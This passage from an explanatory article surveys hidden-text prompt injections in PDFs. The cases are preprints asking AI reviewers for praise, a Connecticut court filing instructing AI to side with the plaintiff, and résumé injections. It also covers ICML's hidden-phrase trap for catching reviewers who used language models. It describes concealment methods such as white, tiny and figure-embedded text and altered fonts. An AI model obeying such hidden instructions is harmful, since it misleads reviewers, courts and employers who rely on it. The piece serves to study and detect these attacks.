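1 − (709/720)²⁰ ≈ 0.27

It would take about 45 copies to reach an even chance of at least one scrambled result. With a quarter as many hidden strings, 99.7% of copies were correct, so the chance of at least one scrambled result in 20 copies would be about 6%.

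Scrambled text is weak evidence on its own, because fonts with missing information can cause it too. Checking for it would also miss Visual Deception and MicroPixel, which left every copy intact.

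## Hidden text found in papers, résumés and court filings

Most hidden text reported in real documents is white or very small. The reports usually describe its colour and size but not which stream it is in, so readers can at best infer its placement from other clues.

### Preprints and published papers

On 1 July 2025, the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Nair (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers*, writes that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and that a reporter who selected all the text in one of them saw a white sentence appear. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* counts 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Some instructions asked only for a positive review, while others gave a detailed framework for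 judging the paper.

The authors hid the sentence in white type, and in some cases very small type, according to the website FirstPrinciples. If they typed the sentence in a word processor or a LaTeX file, it is probably in the page's original stream, but the reports don't confirm this.

*AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* (radiologyai) reports that several authors withdrew their papers and some apologised. Some of the papers had already been accepted at conferences. Other authors defended the instructions as a test of whether reviewers were secretly using AI. But a request for praise is a poor test, because if it works, the author gets a favourable review that looks much like an honest one and has no evidence that the reviewer broke a rule.

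Hidden instructions have since turned up in a journal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), published in November, describes two cases. In one, Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in published papers, searched a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph. The journal version of the paper didn't have the text box. Text in a figure may be in a form XObject, so knowing where it appears on the page doesn't show which stream contains it.

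In the other case, the instruction reached the published article. It was in the data availability statement, in white type too small to read, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*. Readers noticed it, and the authors confirmed adding it while revising the manuscript. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article on 19 November 2026 for breaching its editorial policies.

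New guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

### A court filing with too much white space

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in Connecticut Superior Court filed a motion for a default judgment in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. The motion contained hidden text instructing any AI model to agree with the filing and help undo an earlier decision against him. The court found that the text appeared under the heading and again at the end, according to findings quoted by Masnick and Moody in *prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt. The text was in white 3-point type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

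The court became suspicious because this motion and another filing had more white space than the plaintiff's other documents. According to Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Judge Walter Spader noticed this while reading on paper.

The gaps also suggest that the plaintiff typed the instructions into the document before exporting it, because adding text to a finished PDF doesn't move the visible lines. Text typed before export would normally be in the same stream as the visible text. 404 Media found the hidden text in files from the court's website but doesn't describe the streams.

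The court warned the plaintiff about concealed text and ordered him to explain it at a hearing. He then filed another document with white text, this time nonsense, and on the morning of the hearing he added a hidden greeting and a hidden video link. He told the court that the instructions were an audit of whether it used AI, and that the later messages were jokes.

The judge did not find this credible. In his decision of 6 August, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, he wrote that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions had not affected any ruling. He punished the attempt anyway and compared it to an *ex parte* communication, a message to the court that the other side doesn't see and can't answer.

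The plaintiff lost permission to file electronically and must now file on paper, but his case can continue. The law firm Alston & Bird believes this is the first time a US court has sanctioned a litigant for trying to manipulate a court's AI tool. The judge cited a similar case in Brazil, where the court did use an AI tool and the tool caught the hidden text.

Filing on paper removes white text, which leaves no ink for a scanner to record. The plaintiff objected in an email to 404 Media that light grey text could still survive a clerk's scan. That is possible in principle, as with the near-white text in Murray's tests.

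404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. The white text therefore probably reached the model, but the reply is weak evidence that the model noticed the injection before being asked.

### One résumé in a hundred

The best figures on how common hidden text is come from hiring. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 200,000 résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. They used the PDFs' structure, fonts and colours to look for hidden text, and found injections in about 1% of the résumés. *ResumeShield* (2026), which presents a defence for résumé screening, notes that the study found a rise in injections over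 the preceding one to two years and that background-coloured text was a recurring technique.

Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* loosely describes the injections the study found as hidden instructions, but more than 90% of them contained no explicit instruction. An applicant could, for example, hide a list of skills copied from the job advertisement. Even without a command, the list could affect how a model scores the résumé.

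The Independent reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse also gives a figure of 1%. But Greenhouse counts applications with "resume hacks" of any kind, including AI prompts, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Hidden text may help some applicants. *ResumeShield* cites a controlled study in which added self-promotion reliably improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them added it. In some cases a weaker candidate overtook a stronger one. The 1% figure doesn't show how many real applicants benefited or distinguish between text in new and existing streams.

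### Why the known cases are mostly simple

The Nikkei reporter found hidden text by selecting the text of a page, Brown by searching for a typical word, and the judge by noticing a gap. These methods work well on white or tiny text with familiar wording. They would be much less likely to reveal an altered font, which leaves no blank area on the page.

This makes it risky to conclude from the reports that people rarely use more elaborate methods. Suppose 100 papers contain white text and another 100 contain altered fonts. If readers notice the white text in half of the first group but the altered fonts in only one in 50 of the second, they will report 50 papers with white text and two with altered fonts.

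The résumé study is less open to this bias because Zhang and colleagues examined a large collection instead of waiting for someone to notice a problem. But a scanner finds only the kinds of concealment it checks for. Still, simple methods may in fact be the most common, because a word processor can produce white text in seconds and most applicants and authors have little reason to learn about fonts or streams.

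### How ICML caught reviewers

Conference organisers can also hide text in papers. At ICML 2026, reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned language models, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could require reviewers to follow Policy A. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) write that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A.

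To check compliance, the organisers added a hidden instruction to every submitted PDF, asking a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They based this on the method of Rao, Kumar and colleagues, whose tests with altered fonts and Wingdings appeared earlier. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a marker at random for each paper.
2. Hide an instruction in the PDF that asks a model to put the marker in its review.
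3. Search the submitted reviews of that paper for its marker.

Choosing the marker at random protects honest reviewers, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the instruction can match it only by luck. The organisers can calculate the probability of such a match without making assumptions about how people write.

ICML drew the two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000. Suppose that a review written without AI happens to contain ten phrases from the list. If every phrase is equally likely to be drawn, the chance that the review contains both of the paper's phrases is

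(10 / 170,000) × (9 / 169,999) ≈ 3 in a billion

Even among 30,000 such reviews, the chance of a single false match would be about 0.0001. ICML also calculated 0.0001 for all reviews under Policy A. Most of IntraGuard's tests use common phrases, which don't give honest reviewers this protection.

ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each review to make sure the reviewer wasn't only mentioning the hidden text. The organisers deleted these reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

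ICML gave the heaviest penalty to reviewers who had their own papers at the conference. Authors had to nominate one qualified *reciprocal reviewer* for each paper, and ICML had warned that it could reject all papers by reviewers who failed in their duties. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers' post originally gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506, which they corrected eight days later.

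The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. A reviewer could also remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer, and the method was public for almost all of the review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and paste the answer into the review form.

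They don't say in their post how the text was hidden or which stream it was in. In their example of a protected ICML manuscript, Ma and colleagues give only the text's position on the page.

### The dispute over traps for reviewers

The main argument for this use is that it produces better evidence. A program that judges whether a review "sounds like" AI can mistake a person's style for a machine's, and the reviewer has little way to prove otherwise. A match with two random phrases is much harder to explain innocently. ICML also hopes that strong penalties will deter others. That is plausible, since reviewers who know about the trap may decide that breaking the rule isn't worth the risk, but the post doesn't compare the results with a year without hidden text.

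Others object to the trap itself. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for another conference, NeurIPS, complained on social media about hidden instructions in the papers they had received. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, argued that a conference can't build a healthy reviewing culture by "treating your reviewers as suspects". This objection is weaker at ICML, where the reviewers had explicitly accepted a ban, but it applies whether or not the trap catches the right people.

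The organisers also change files that other people wrote, so a reviewer who finds a hidden instruction may suspect manipulation by the authors, especially after the 2025 cases. Because ICML marked every paper, the instruction could also reach models that reviewers used legitimately under Policy B. ICML took no action against those reviewers, but the hidden text could still have affected the help they got. Rejecting a paper for its reciprocal reviewer's conduct can also punish co-authors who did nothing wrong.

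The low false-alarm rate applies only to accidental matches, where the reviewer hasn't read the phrases in the file. A blind reviewer's screen reader may read the hidden text aloud, and the reviewer could reasonably take it for a request from the conference and include both phrases. The review would then match even though the reviewer hadn't used a language model. ICML's manual check would catch a review that discusses the hidden text, but not necessarily one that follows the instruction. The post says that a person reading the PDF wouldn't directly see the text, and doesn't mention screen readers.

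Organisers could label the hidden text as an artifact, so that screen readers skip it in a properly tagged PDF. But an extractor that respects the label might skip it too, and the trap would fail. It would be safer to give reviewers who use screen readers a copy without the hidden text, or to tell all reviewers to ignore any instructions in a manuscript and report them.
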